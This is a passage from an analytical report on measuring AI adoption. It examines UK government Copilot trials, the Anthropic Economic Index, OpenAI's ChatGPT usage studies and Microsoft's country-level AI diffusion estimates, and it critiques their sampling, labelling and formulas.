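AI use through personal accounts is the hardest to track. In December 2025, Spell used a free ChatGPT account to adapt data-centre regulations proposed in another county to his city, Kingsland. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the resulting ordinance, which the city council passed less than three months later. Because the account was free, Kingsland had no AI contract or payment that would have revealed this use.

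### Logged use in the British trials

The British trials have a clearer denominator, because departments know how many people had a licence. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies from October to December 2024. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12, had 1,000 licences and published its own results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions, another of the 12, continued its trial until March 2025 and reported on it in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026).

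| Trial | Source | Definition of use | Share of licence holders or respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 public bodies | Logs | At least once in the past 30 days | About 80% |
| Business and Trade | Logs | At least once in the week | 64% |
| Business and Trade | Logs | On an average working day | 30% |
| 12 public bodies | Survey | Several times a day | 39% |
| Work and Pensions | Survey | Daily | 65% |

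Usage figures in the logs vary mostly because they cover periods of different lengths. The Department for Business and Trade took its 30% figure to mean that around 30% of licence holders used Copilot every working day, but different people may have used it on different days. If 30% were active on each of five days and 64% at some point in the week, the average active user used Copilot on about 2.3 days (0.30 × 5 ÷ 0.64). The department's dashboard had no data on individuals, so it could not show how many people used Copilot every day.

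Use was also light. Over 63 working days, the dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user, or 1.14 a day.

Surveys of the same trials probably overrepresented enthusiasts. In the cross-government trial, logs showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used Copilot in the past 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. The periods differ, so some of the 20% may have used it earlier. But only 7,115 of the 20,000 participants answered the survey, and people who had given up on Copilot had little reason to respond.

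### Time saved, as reported and as observed

The Government Digital Service's best-known result, that Copilot saved users 26 minutes a day, comes entirely from the survey. Respondents chose a range for how much time they saved each day, and the researchers averaged the midpoints, counting the highest range as 60 minutes.

The Department for Business and Trade collected more detailed data by asking licence holders to record, for one week, each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. If they discarded the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost. This reduced the average saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours.

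Multiplying the adjusted saving for each type of task by the number of diary entries gives roughly two hours a week per respondent, or 25 minutes a working day. This is very close to the Government Digital Service's 26 minutes, but the agreement only weakly supports either figure, because both depend on people's guesses about how long they would have taken without Copilot.

The department tested those guesses by watching 11 people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without:

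| Task | Saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 48 min | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s |
| Writing an email | 12 min | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s |
| Making slides | None | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s |
| Analysing data | 36 min | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s |

The reports task supports the diaries. For data analysis, the diaries show a large saving, while the observed Copilot users were slower and less accurate. Copilot users made slides faster, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for those made without Copilot. The department concluded that bias had only a small effect on the diary results, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. However, each time in the table is an average for two or three people, so one unusually skilled person could have changed the average a lot.

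Another weakness of the diaries is that only 32% of licence holders returned a usable one, and volunteers were about twice as likely to do so as staff the department had picked at random. The department did not adjust for this, because the two groups were similarly satisfied with Copilot. It did not report whether their time savings were also similar.

The department found that most licence holders kept using Copilot throughout the pilot, and that 72% of diary respondents were satisfied with it. It found no robust evidence that the reported time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. But the department had not made productivity a main aim and collected little data on it. It also had no measurements from before the pilot, so it could not compare people's work before and after they got Copilot.

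### The later evaluation at Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions added a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without, asked how long they spent on eight routine tasks, and adjusted for differences such as grade, age and type of job. It estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day.

That figure is an average across the eight tasks, not a daily total, so it isn't comparable with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial. The department's separate estimates add up to 155 minutes a day for someone who does all eight tasks. Yet only 30% of users said that Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, which suggests that the comparison overstates the effect.

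The estimate also depends heavily on an adjustment for people's interest in AI, which raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department explains the increase by saying that people keen on AI would spend longer on these tasks without Copilot. That is possible, but licences went to volunteers and people nominated by their colleagues, and the department had no objective measure of time to check the adjustment against.

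Pennsylvania's government reported a much higher figure from a pilot, saying that ChatGPT saved 175 state employees about 95 minutes a day in 2024, according to WPSU. Without logs or a comparison group for that pilot, there is no good way to tell how much of the difference from the British results is real.

### Using the logs to check broader measures

Logs can help estimate how many people with access to AI use it. At the Department for Business and Trade's rates, about 2.2 million of the 3.4 million people with access through the federal OneGov deals would use AI in a given week and 1 million on a given working day. These figures are only illustrative. Most of the British staff had volunteered, which would make the rates too high for a whole workforce. But they were using a 2024 version of Copilot, and AI has improved greatly since then, which could make the rates too low for today.

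Staff records can also show how much a count of purchases misses. Pennsylvania pays more than $7,500 a month for about 300 employees to use OpenAI's tools. Another 2,200 or so use tools such as Copilot that are covered by the state's general Microsoft licence, so a search for AI spending could miss them.

The logs could help test AI-text detectors because they provide real government documents whose origin is known, which are rare. Researchers could run a detector on the Bellingham letter or the Kingsland ordinance and see whether it flags the passages that ChatGPT wrote.

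This evidence doesn't provide a national adoption rate. Fifteen jurisdictions in five states are a small and unrepresentative sample, though the number of threads makes it look larger. Spell's account holds 61% as many conversations as all of GovChat, so adding one such user to a collection of that size could change every percentage in it. Transformer cites a Gallup figure that more than 40% of US public-sector employees used AI for work in 2025, but GovChat can't be used to check this because it has no data on non-users.

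The British trials count non-users, but only among people with licences, and the Department for Work and Pensions gave none to frontline staff such as those in job centres. To estimate a national rate, researchers would need the number of active users and the number of employees at a random sample of public bodies, including those with no official chatbot. Dashboards like Microsoft's already count active users, so public bodies could publish much of this data without releasing anyone's chats. The data would still miss staff's use of AI through personal accounts.

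## Usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI

Governments have released a few thousand of their officials' chats, but the companies that run the chatbots hold far larger records. Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics from theirs. Anthropic has published its Anthropic Economic Index every few months since February 2025. The index describes in detail what people use Claude for, but it is a poor measure of how many people or organisations use AI.

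### From a conversation to a statistic

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) uses a random sample of 1 million conversations that people with free or Pro accounts had with Claude between 4 and 11 August 2025. It excludes conversations that Anthropic had flagged as possible safety violations. For business use, it draws on another million records from the API, each consisting of one prompt and Claude's reply. The report samples conversations rather than people, so someone who started 30 chats that week counts 30 times as much as someone who started one.

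The researchers write a question, such as whether the user wants help with work, coursework or something personal, and Claude answers it for every sampled chat. The researchers do not read the chats themselves.

Claude also matches conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government database that lists what people in each occupation do. Anthropic explained in the first edition that studying tasks sometimes makes more sense than studying whole occupations. If someone pastes in a program that crashes and asks for a fix, Claude might match the conversation to the O*NET task of modifying software to correct errors, which the Index counts under computer and mathematical occupations. The match would be the same whether the user was a programmer, a biologist or a student.

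Anthropic then adds up the labels and publishes only totals. To protect privacy, it drops any country, or any combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or five accounts. In a country with 1,000 sampled conversations, a task that makes up 1% of use would have ten conversations, so it would be left out of the published data.

The results depend partly on which version of Claude labels the conversations. The Index calls a conversation "automation" if the user hands over a task with little input beyond feedback, and "augmentation" if the user works on it with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. The automation share of the August 2025 chats was 49% when one model labelled them and 45% when an older one did. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the share was four percentage points lower three months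 later, but they had also switched to a newer model for the labelling. They describe the effects of such switches as usually modest, though the reported fall is no larger than the difference between the two models on the August chats.

### Use relative to population

To compare countries, Appel and colleagues calculate an index of use per person:

index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of people aged 15 to 64

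The United States had 21.6% of conversations in August 2025 and an index of 3.62, which implies that it had about 6.0% of the working-age population. India had 7.2% of conversations, the second-highest share in the world, but an index of only 0.27:

- United States: 21.6 ÷ 6.0 ≈ 3.6
- India: 7.2 ÷ 26.7 ≈ 0.27

Americans therefore used Claude about 13 times as much as Indians per working-age person. India has less than 20% of the world's working-age people, so the 26.7% figure probably excludes some countries, presumably those where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

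The index can't show whether use is growing. If every country doubled its use, every country's index would stay the same. India's could fall while Indians used Claude more, if use grew faster elsewhere. The index also isn't an adoption rate, because it combines the number of users with how much each one uses Claude.

Estimates for small countries are also imprecise. Malta's index of 2.83 comes from 283 conversations, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of roughly 0.3 either way, and more if a few people had many of the chats. Anthropic locates users by their internet address and excludes connections it identifies as coming from virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the user's location. Abuse can distort the figures too. Utah had the second-highest index among US states, after Washington, DC, and Appel and colleagues found that a notable part of its traffic might come from coordinated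 abuse, though they believe this did not drive the result.

Income explains much of the difference in Claude use between countries. A country with 1% higher GDP per working-age person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person. The index doesn't cover rival chatbots, so some of that difference may reflect who can afford Claude or has heard of it rather than who uses AI.

### What changed between editions

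The Index has tracked how much use falls into the ten most common tasks. The first three rows below come from Appel and colleagues, and the last from the March edition (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Top ten tasks, share of chats | Top ten tasks, share of API records |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | Not measured |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

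The drop to 19% partly reflects people finding new uses for AI. More casual users signed up around February, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chats. But part of the drop came from programmers moving from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic appears in the API data. Students' winter holidays also contributed, as coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats. Almost none of the tasks in the February sample were new to the Index.

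The move to Claude Code didn't raise API concentration by much, because the agent splits a coding job into many small calls and Claude labels them as different tasks. The way a product divides up work can therefore change the measured variety of tasks even if its users do the same work.

In November 2025, 74% of API records were for work, compared with 46% of chats. About three quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with less than half of chats. Office and administrative tasks, including sorting email, processing invoices and scheduling, grew by three percentage points in three months to 13% of API records. The API records are some of the most useful material in the Index for studying institutions, because they cover AI built into companies' own software, which surveys easily miss.

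Use per person became more equal across US states. After comparing August with November 2025, Appel and colleagues estimated that states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years. With three more months of data, Anthropic revised the estimate to five to nine years, which shows that a forecast from two editions is unreliable. The gap between countries widened slightly, as the 20 countries with the highest use per person increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

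### The redesign for long-running agents

Anthropic redesigned the Index in June 2026 because chat transcripts no longer captured much of what people did with Claude. In the chat window and Cowork, an agent for tasks beyond coding, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 exchanges, compared with a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session that produced one. Counting prompts would make the Claude Code user look much less active, although both users got an article.

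Counting conversations has the opposite problem, because large and small jobs each count once. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, so the app took at least 15 times as much computation as the explanation.

To address this, the new edition labels what each conversation produced. Claude found an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Claude also rated how much the user left to its judgement, on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task.

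Anthropic also switched from one-week samples to daily ones. Personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample from mid-April would have greatly exaggerated how much people use Claude for tax. Daily sampling makes such errors easier to spot, but it makes the new figures harder to compare with those from the earlier one-week samples.

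The June edition appears to be the latest, as Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still gave 26 June as its last update in mid-November 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Research* also lists newer, separate studies, including interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and an analysis of 207,000 scientific research sessions.

### The survey linked to usage

Logs don't show what job someone has or what they expect from AI, so in April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users. It linked each person's answers to up to 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. After dropping people with fewer than five sessions, Anthropic had about 9,700 respondents.

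The respondents are very unlike the workforce. Computing occupations make up about 30% of respondents but only 4% of US employment, and women make up 12% of respondents. Reweighting could correct the mix of occupations by counting each computing respondent as about 0.13 of a person and everyone else as about 1.4. But it couldn't make the sample represent people who don't use Claude, or who use it fewer than five times in the period.

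Linking survey answers to usage logs also helps check the task labels. Managers are 23% of respondents, but management tasks are only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things. A manager who has Claude polish a report, for example, would probably be counted under editing. Managers might also be more willing to answer surveys, but a gap that large suggests task labels are a poor way to infer who is using AI. Bick and colleagues found a similar problem with the labels on ChatGPT conversations.

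Anthropic asked survey respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Nearly six in ten expected that share to be higher in 12 months, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. About 10% thought they would likely lose their job within a year. People who delegated more to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job prospects, though enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegation and the optimism.

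Respondents estimated that AI could already do a larger share of their occupation's tasks than appears in Claude's logs. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people use AI for more than the logs show. That may well be true, but respondents may not use AI for everything they think it could do. An accountant might think Claude could prepare a whole tax return and still never ask it to.

### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

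The most detailed public study of ordinary ChatGPT use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues. They used language models to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, so no researcher had to read them. The study covers personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans but leaves out the plans OpenAI sells to companies and universities. It also leaves out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and deleted conversations.

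Because the study also gives total message numbers, it shows how misleading shares can be:

| ChatGPT messages per day | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) |
| Other | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million |

The share of ChatGPT messages that were about work fell from nearly half to about a quarter, even though the number of work messages more than tripled. Someone who saw only the percentages might have concluded that people were using ChatGPT less for work.

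The same problem affects the Anthropic Economic Index. Its editions up to March 2026 report shares of samples with a fixed size of 1 million, so they can't show total growth. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude chats in March 2025 to 34% in November. If the total number of chats doubled in that time, the number of chats about these tasks would still have increased by 70%.

The two companies' logs also differ greatly in content. About 4% of ChatGPT messages were about computer programming, while computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude chats in August 2025. The categories don't match exactly, and one study counts messages while the other counts conversations, but those differences are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. Claude attracts far more programmers, so a forecaster with only Anthropic's data would think of AI mainly as a tool for writing software, and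 one with only OpenAI's data might miss how far AI had spread among programmers.

The ChatGPT Enterprise study by Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues covers some of the accounts that the earlier consumer study left out, but only at US listed companies, so it leaves out ministries, charities and small private firms. The two studies also can't simply be added together. If a bank's employee uses a personal account for work, the consumer study may include those messages, but there is no way to link them to the bank.

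### The traffic that the samples miss

Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that the Index reflects the use of Claude and not the whole labour market. One provider's logs are enough to show that someone uses AI for a given task, but they are much weaker evidence that few people do.

Anthropic's heaviest users are also very unusual. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In the survey by Yotzov and his co-authors, US employees averaged about 1.8 hours a week with AI of any kind. The agent may work alone for some of the 20 hours, but no plausible correction for that would make these users typical.

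The samples also miss much of Claude's own traffic. The January 2026 edition covered chats on the Free, Pro and Max plans, which people mostly get for themselves. It left out employees' chats on the plans that Anthropic sells to organisations. Those chats would show how staff at a company or ministry use Claude with their employer's approval.

The API data include only companies that buy directly from Anthropic, so they leave out the many organisations that use Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. For the September 2025 edition, Appel and colleagues drew their sample from customers who made up roughly half of direct API use. They note that Anthropic handles the data in line with its contracts and privacy policies, which may be why the other half is missing. If a third of all API use went through cloud providers, the sample would represent half of the remaining two thirds, or about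 a third of the total.

These gaps probably affect the institutions that matter most for this kind of research. A bank, hospital or defence ministry is more likely than a small software company to insist on strict privacy terms or to buy through a cloud provider it already uses. The Index could therefore record almost no use by such institutions even if they used Claude heavily. When their traffic is in the sample, the published figures still don't identify them, whereas GovChat does.

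### Claude's judgement of its own work

Appel and colleagues also used Claude to assess whether it had completed each task successfully. By this measure, 67% of chats and 49% of API records were rated successful. Part of the difference could arise because a chat can include several rounds of corrections, while an API record contains only one prompt and one reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job.

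The researchers checked the labels against a person's ratings of a small set of chats, which Anthropic was allowed to read because the users had sent feedback. For the API, they used internal and artificial examples. They concluded that the labels were directionally accurate, meaning that chats with a higher success score probably did go better on average. That supports comparing success across tasks more than it supports the 67% itself. For example, Claude's rating of personal tasks (78%) above software development (61%) is more believable than either number.

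Claude's errors could easily go unnoticed. If it gives a wrong answer about pension rules and the user says thank you, the user may think the chat succeeded and Claude may label it a success. A user who stops replying may have got what they needed or given up. Anthropic also changes the model that does the labelling, so a later edition could show a higher success rate just because the new model applies a looser standard.

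METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has provided some outside evidence for another of Claude's estimates, how long coding tasks take. It compared Claude's guesses with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). However, a correlation can't rule out a constant bias. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect but the estimated time savings would still be far too large.

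### Who decides what gets published

Both companies choose what to study in their usage data and which results to publish. Researchers studying the spread of AI would want to know total use, the names of large customers and the traffic of government clients, but all three are commercially sensitive. An AI company also has an interest in showing that its product is popular and useful, so it may be less likely to publish embarrassing findings, even if the figures it does publish are accurate.

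To reduce this dependence, *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the American advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, recommended that companies include information about use in their transparency reports, share more data directly with researchers and build tools that let users donate their own records. Donation would give companies less control over which records researchers see, but it would bring back the problem of relying on volunteers, since people with embarrassing or confidential chats would be less likely to donate them.

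Anthropic has partly addressed the criticism by publishing the Index's aggregated data for anyone to download, and outside economists have used them. Researchers can recalculate the country figures or group the tasks differently, but they can't check whether Claude labelled a conversation correctly, because the files contain no conversations.

In spring 2026 Anthropic also let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations. It kept the right to review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that might help people break its rules, but otherwise the groups could publish what they liked. In each study, Anthropic changed or removed less than 5% of the categories, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones.

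The Stanford group found that over half of Claude conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, the person set the direction. People usually adapted Claude's output before using it, although logs are weak evidence of this.

The outside groups couldn't read the conversations either. Anthropic admits that the results are sensitive to how researchers word their questions and that errors are hard to catch. Its own staff revise a question over several weeks to address this. The outside groups had to test their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, where they could compare the labels with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which has less casual and creative use.

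OpenAI's 2025 study involved outside academics, including David Deming, who also works on the Real-Time Population Survey. Their involvement gives readers some assurance about the methods, but other researchers can't repeat the analysis with different definitions because OpenAI has not released the messages. Releasing them would seriously breach users' privacy. It would be more practical for both companies to publish total active users and messages by type of account and country. Researchers could then turn the shares into amounts without any chats being exposed.

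## Microsoft's estimates of AI use by country

Microsoft can see visits to many companies' chatbots because so many computers run Windows, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can each see only the use of their own products. Microsoft uses records of these visits to estimate what share of each country's people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) puts the share at 17.8% worldwide, 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft observes use on computers directly but has to estimate use on phones, so the figures are least reliable where most people go online by phone.

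### What counts as using AI

*Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, explains the method. It starts with usage telemetry, mainly from Windows computers and tablets, whose users can opt out of sharing it. The telemetry shows visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's own Copilot, DeepSeek and the image generator Midjourney.

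According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), a person who visits once during the period counts as a user. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) describes the measure as how many people use AI daily, which would be a much stricter test.

Microsoft leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded activity a month, since they may do most of their computing on another device. The 90 minutes cover all recorded activity, not just time spent with AI, so someone who works on a Windows computer all month and opens ChatGPT once still counts. This answers the newsletter AIport's objection that the threshold excludes people who use AI only briefly.

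### From computers to the whole population

Misra and colleagues summarise the calculation as a product of three numbers:

AI user share = share of observed users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

In practice they handle phones in a separate step. Multiplying the first two numbers gives *D*, the share of people who use AI on a computer. They multiply *D* by *R*, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in that country, to estimate the share who use AI on a phone. They then add the two shares and subtract the people who probably do both:

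AI user share = *D* + *RD* − (*D* × *RD*)

Suppose 40% of observed users visit an AI service and half the population has a computer, so *D* is 20%. The result then depends heavily on the mobile ratio:

| Mobile-to-desktop ratio | AI on a computer | AI on a phone | Estimated overlap | AI user share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 2% | 28% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 8% | 52% |

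Microsoft would have observed exactly the same visits in all three cases.

The ratio comes from the web analytics company StatCounter and measures web traffic. Phones could generate twice as much traffic as computers without twice as many people using AI on them. Microsoft also assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as other web use, which Misra and colleagues admit is difficult to validate.

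Another weak point is the formula's assumption that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues expect the true overlap between the two groups to be larger, which they say could cause a slight overestimate, but the overestimate might be more than slight. In the middle row of the table, if three quarters of the computer users also used AI on a phone, the overlap would be 15% and the AI user share 25%, not 36%.

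To limit extreme values, Microsoft replaces any mobile ratio more than 1.8 times the regional average with that average. As a result, slightly heavier reliance on phones can lower the estimate for a phone-first country. For example, if the regional average is 2 and a country's *D* is 5%, a ratio of 3.5 gives an AI user share of 21.6%. Microsoft would replace a ratio of 3.7 with 2, which would lower the estimate to 14.5%.

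### Adjustments for computers and missing data

The second input, the share of people with a computer, is also an estimate. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to get the total number of computers and tablets, then divides that by the working-age population. Some countries have more than one device per person, so Microsoft converts the results to a scale:

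computer share = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's devices per person − lowest country's) ÷ (90th percentile − lowest country's)

The formula therefore gives the country with the fewest devices per person a value of 10%, however few it has. If only 2% of its people had a computer, that value would be five times too high. Misra and colleagues add the 0.1 to avoid unrealistically low estimates for poor countries.

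This may have affected one of their main findings. They estimate that 23% of internet users in the 15 countries with the least internet access use AI, compared with 20% in the other countries, and conclude that the main obstacle is access, not lack of demand. But the 0.1 raises the estimates most where computers are rarest, which could account for part of the difference. Microsoft also observes only Windows users, who in these countries are probably richer and better educated than people who go online only by phone.

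The paper also reports a correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person. Some of that correlation comes from the method, because a larger share of people in richer countries have a computer and the formula multiplies by that share.

Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft also blends the country's observed rate with the global average. The fewer people share data, the more weight it gives the global average. If people in a country share data at half the average rate, each figure gets half the weight, so an observed rate of 40% and a global average of 20% would give 30%. This adjustment lowers the estimate for countries above the global average and raises it for countries below it, so AIport's complaint that it undercounts AI use is true only for countries above the average.

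### Results up to mid-2026

Microsoft released figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September. The last column below comes from the Emirati newspaper البيان's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026), and the other columns come from Microsoft's publications.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
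|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | 32.3% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
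| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The United States stayed in 21st place, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), but its rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, more than the world average did. MediaPost's headline says that the country stalled, which is true only of its rank. Ranks are also a poor guide in this part of the list because the rates are so close. In the first quarter, only 0.3 percentage points separated the United States from Poland in 24th place, and the adjustments could easily shift a rate by far more than that.

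Microsoft emphasises that the gap between the Global North and South is widening, and it did grow from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points over the four periods. In relative terms it barely changed, with the North's rate going from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. The formula makes a widening gap in points likely. For example, if the share of observed users who visit AI services rose by a tenth everywhere, a country at 30% would gain about three points and a country at 10% about one.

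Microsoft's estimates are more trustworthy for growth within a country than for the level of AI use, because the number of computers and the split between phones and computers usually change slowly. South Korea's rise of almost 15 points in about a year is probably real. Microsoft attributes it partly to government policy and partly to better Korean in OpenAI's GPT-5 model. ChatGPT use surged in South Korea after the model's release.

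Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) also reports that "intensity of use" increased in the leading countries. It cites the 26 economies where more than 30% of people now use AI, but this shows wider adoption rather than more intensive use.

### Countries with little data

Misra and colleagues warn that telemetry is limited in Russia and Iran, and partly limited in China. The problem looks serious in China, where, according to AIport, official statistics for 2025 show about 36.5% of the population using generative AI, compared with 16.3% in Microsoft's data. The official rate covers the whole population, including small children, so the rate for working-age people would probably be higher.

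One reason for the gap is that Microsoft's list of 19 services leaves out Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot that reportedly has more than 100 million daily users. Microsoft estimates that 195 million people in China use AI, or 20% of the working-age population. Doubao's daily users alone would be about a tenth of that population, although many of them may also use a service on the list. AIport points out that Microsoft also misses AI inside other apps, such as the Yuanbao assistant in the messaging app WeChat.

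Microsoft's technical paper gives two figures for China's rate of AI use, 20% and 15.4%, apparently because the first is a recent three-month average and the second includes months before DeepSeek launched its chatbot in January 2025. Misra and colleagues found that China's rate more than doubled from 8% after the launch. The telemetry can evidently detect a sudden change within months, even if it misses a large part of total use.

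The Russian parliamentarian Anton Gorelkin questioned the estimates because Microsoft had withdrawn from the country. Yet Microsoft's report for the first quarter of 2026 lists Russia and Iran among the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest, with increases of 24.6% and 31.4% since the first half of 2025. Microsoft gets so little telemetry from these countries that some of that growth could come from changes in which people still send data.

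People in all three countries often reach foreign chatbots through VPNs, so Microsoft may count them in the wrong country. Suppose Microsoft observes 20 million people in a large country, 2 million of whom use AI, and 2 million people in a small country, 1 million of whom use AI. If 200,000 of the large country's AI users connect through the small country, the large country's observed rate falls from 10% to 9.1% and the small country's rises from 50% to 54.5%. The technical paper describes no correction for this, and the real size of the error is unknown.

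For 36 of the 147 economies, Microsoft has too little data for a national estimate and uses a regional average, so Nigeria has the same 8.71% as Niger, Mali and at least eight other countries. Dividing a regional average by a country's share of people online can give absurd results. The paper's table implies that 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, a higher share than in France.

### Comparison with Claude use and surveys

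Claude's usage records show that Americans used Claude about 13 times as much as Indians per working-age person in August 2025. Microsoft's estimates for the first half of that year show a much smaller gap. They put the rate of AI use at 26.3% in the United States and 14.2% in India, a ratio of 1.8. Microsoft's measure is the better guide to how many people use AI at all because, unlike Claude's index, it counts each person once across many services.

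The survey of workers by Bick and colleagues and the survey of executives rank countries differently:

| | Microsoft, people aged 15–64, early 2026 | Workers, early 2026 | Executives, around the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 36% | 71% |
| Australia | 39.5% | – | 59% |
| United States | 31.3% | 43% | 78% |
| Germany | 31.1% | – | 65% |
| Italy | 30.2% | 26% | – |

The United States leads both surveys but is 11 points behind the United Kingdom in Microsoft's estimates. Americans may use AI more at work and less at home than the British, but Microsoft's American figure also looks too low. Around 70% of working-age Americans have jobs. If 43% of those workers use AI at work, they alone make up 30% of the working-age population. That leaves only about one point of Microsoft's estimate for students, people without jobs and workers who use AI only at home. Either the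 survey figure is too high or Microsoft is missing many American users. It could be missing them if people with Macs and iPhones use AI more than Windows users do, since its method assumes that they behave alike.

Misra and colleagues' other checks are weak. The five countries they rank highest also rank in the top 20 of several AI indices, but some indices, such as Oxford Insights' index of government AI readiness, measure something other than use. They also cite Google data in which Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama show unusually high interest in ChatGPT. Yet in their own table, only 12% of Sri Lanka's internet users and 16% of Peru's use AI, both below the 20% average for countries with better internet access.

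### Why a population rate says little about institutions

A nurse who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts the same in Microsoft's data as one who uses it to write up patients' notes. The measure also covers students and people without jobs. Each of the 15 US counties with the highest rates in Microsoft's estimates has a college or university, according to Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026). Student use probably explains much of this pattern, so a high local rate is poor evidence that the area's hospitals or councils use AI.

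The county figures are also less direct than the national ones. *AI Diffusion US Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to compensate for small samples and errors in locating users by internet address. The model estimates a county's AI use partly from its neighbours and its demographics. If someone used the county figures to test whether those demographics predict AI use, the result would partly reflect the model's assumptions.

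Microsoft's measure also misses AI that organisations use through an API or run on their own servers, because these uses don't involve visiting a chatbot. *Global AI adoption in 2025* gives early government adoption as one reason countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead. That may be right, but the measure can't confirm it because it doesn't count government use separately.

Government workers are also too few to have much effect on the national rate. The 3.4 million people with access to AI through the US government's OneGov deals make up less than 2% of working-age Americans. Even if none of them had ever used AI and all of them started in the same quarter, the rate would rise by less than two points, about as much as it rose in the second quarter of 2026. Anyone who already used chatbots at home wouldn't add to the increase.

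## Estimating AI-assisted writing from word frequencies

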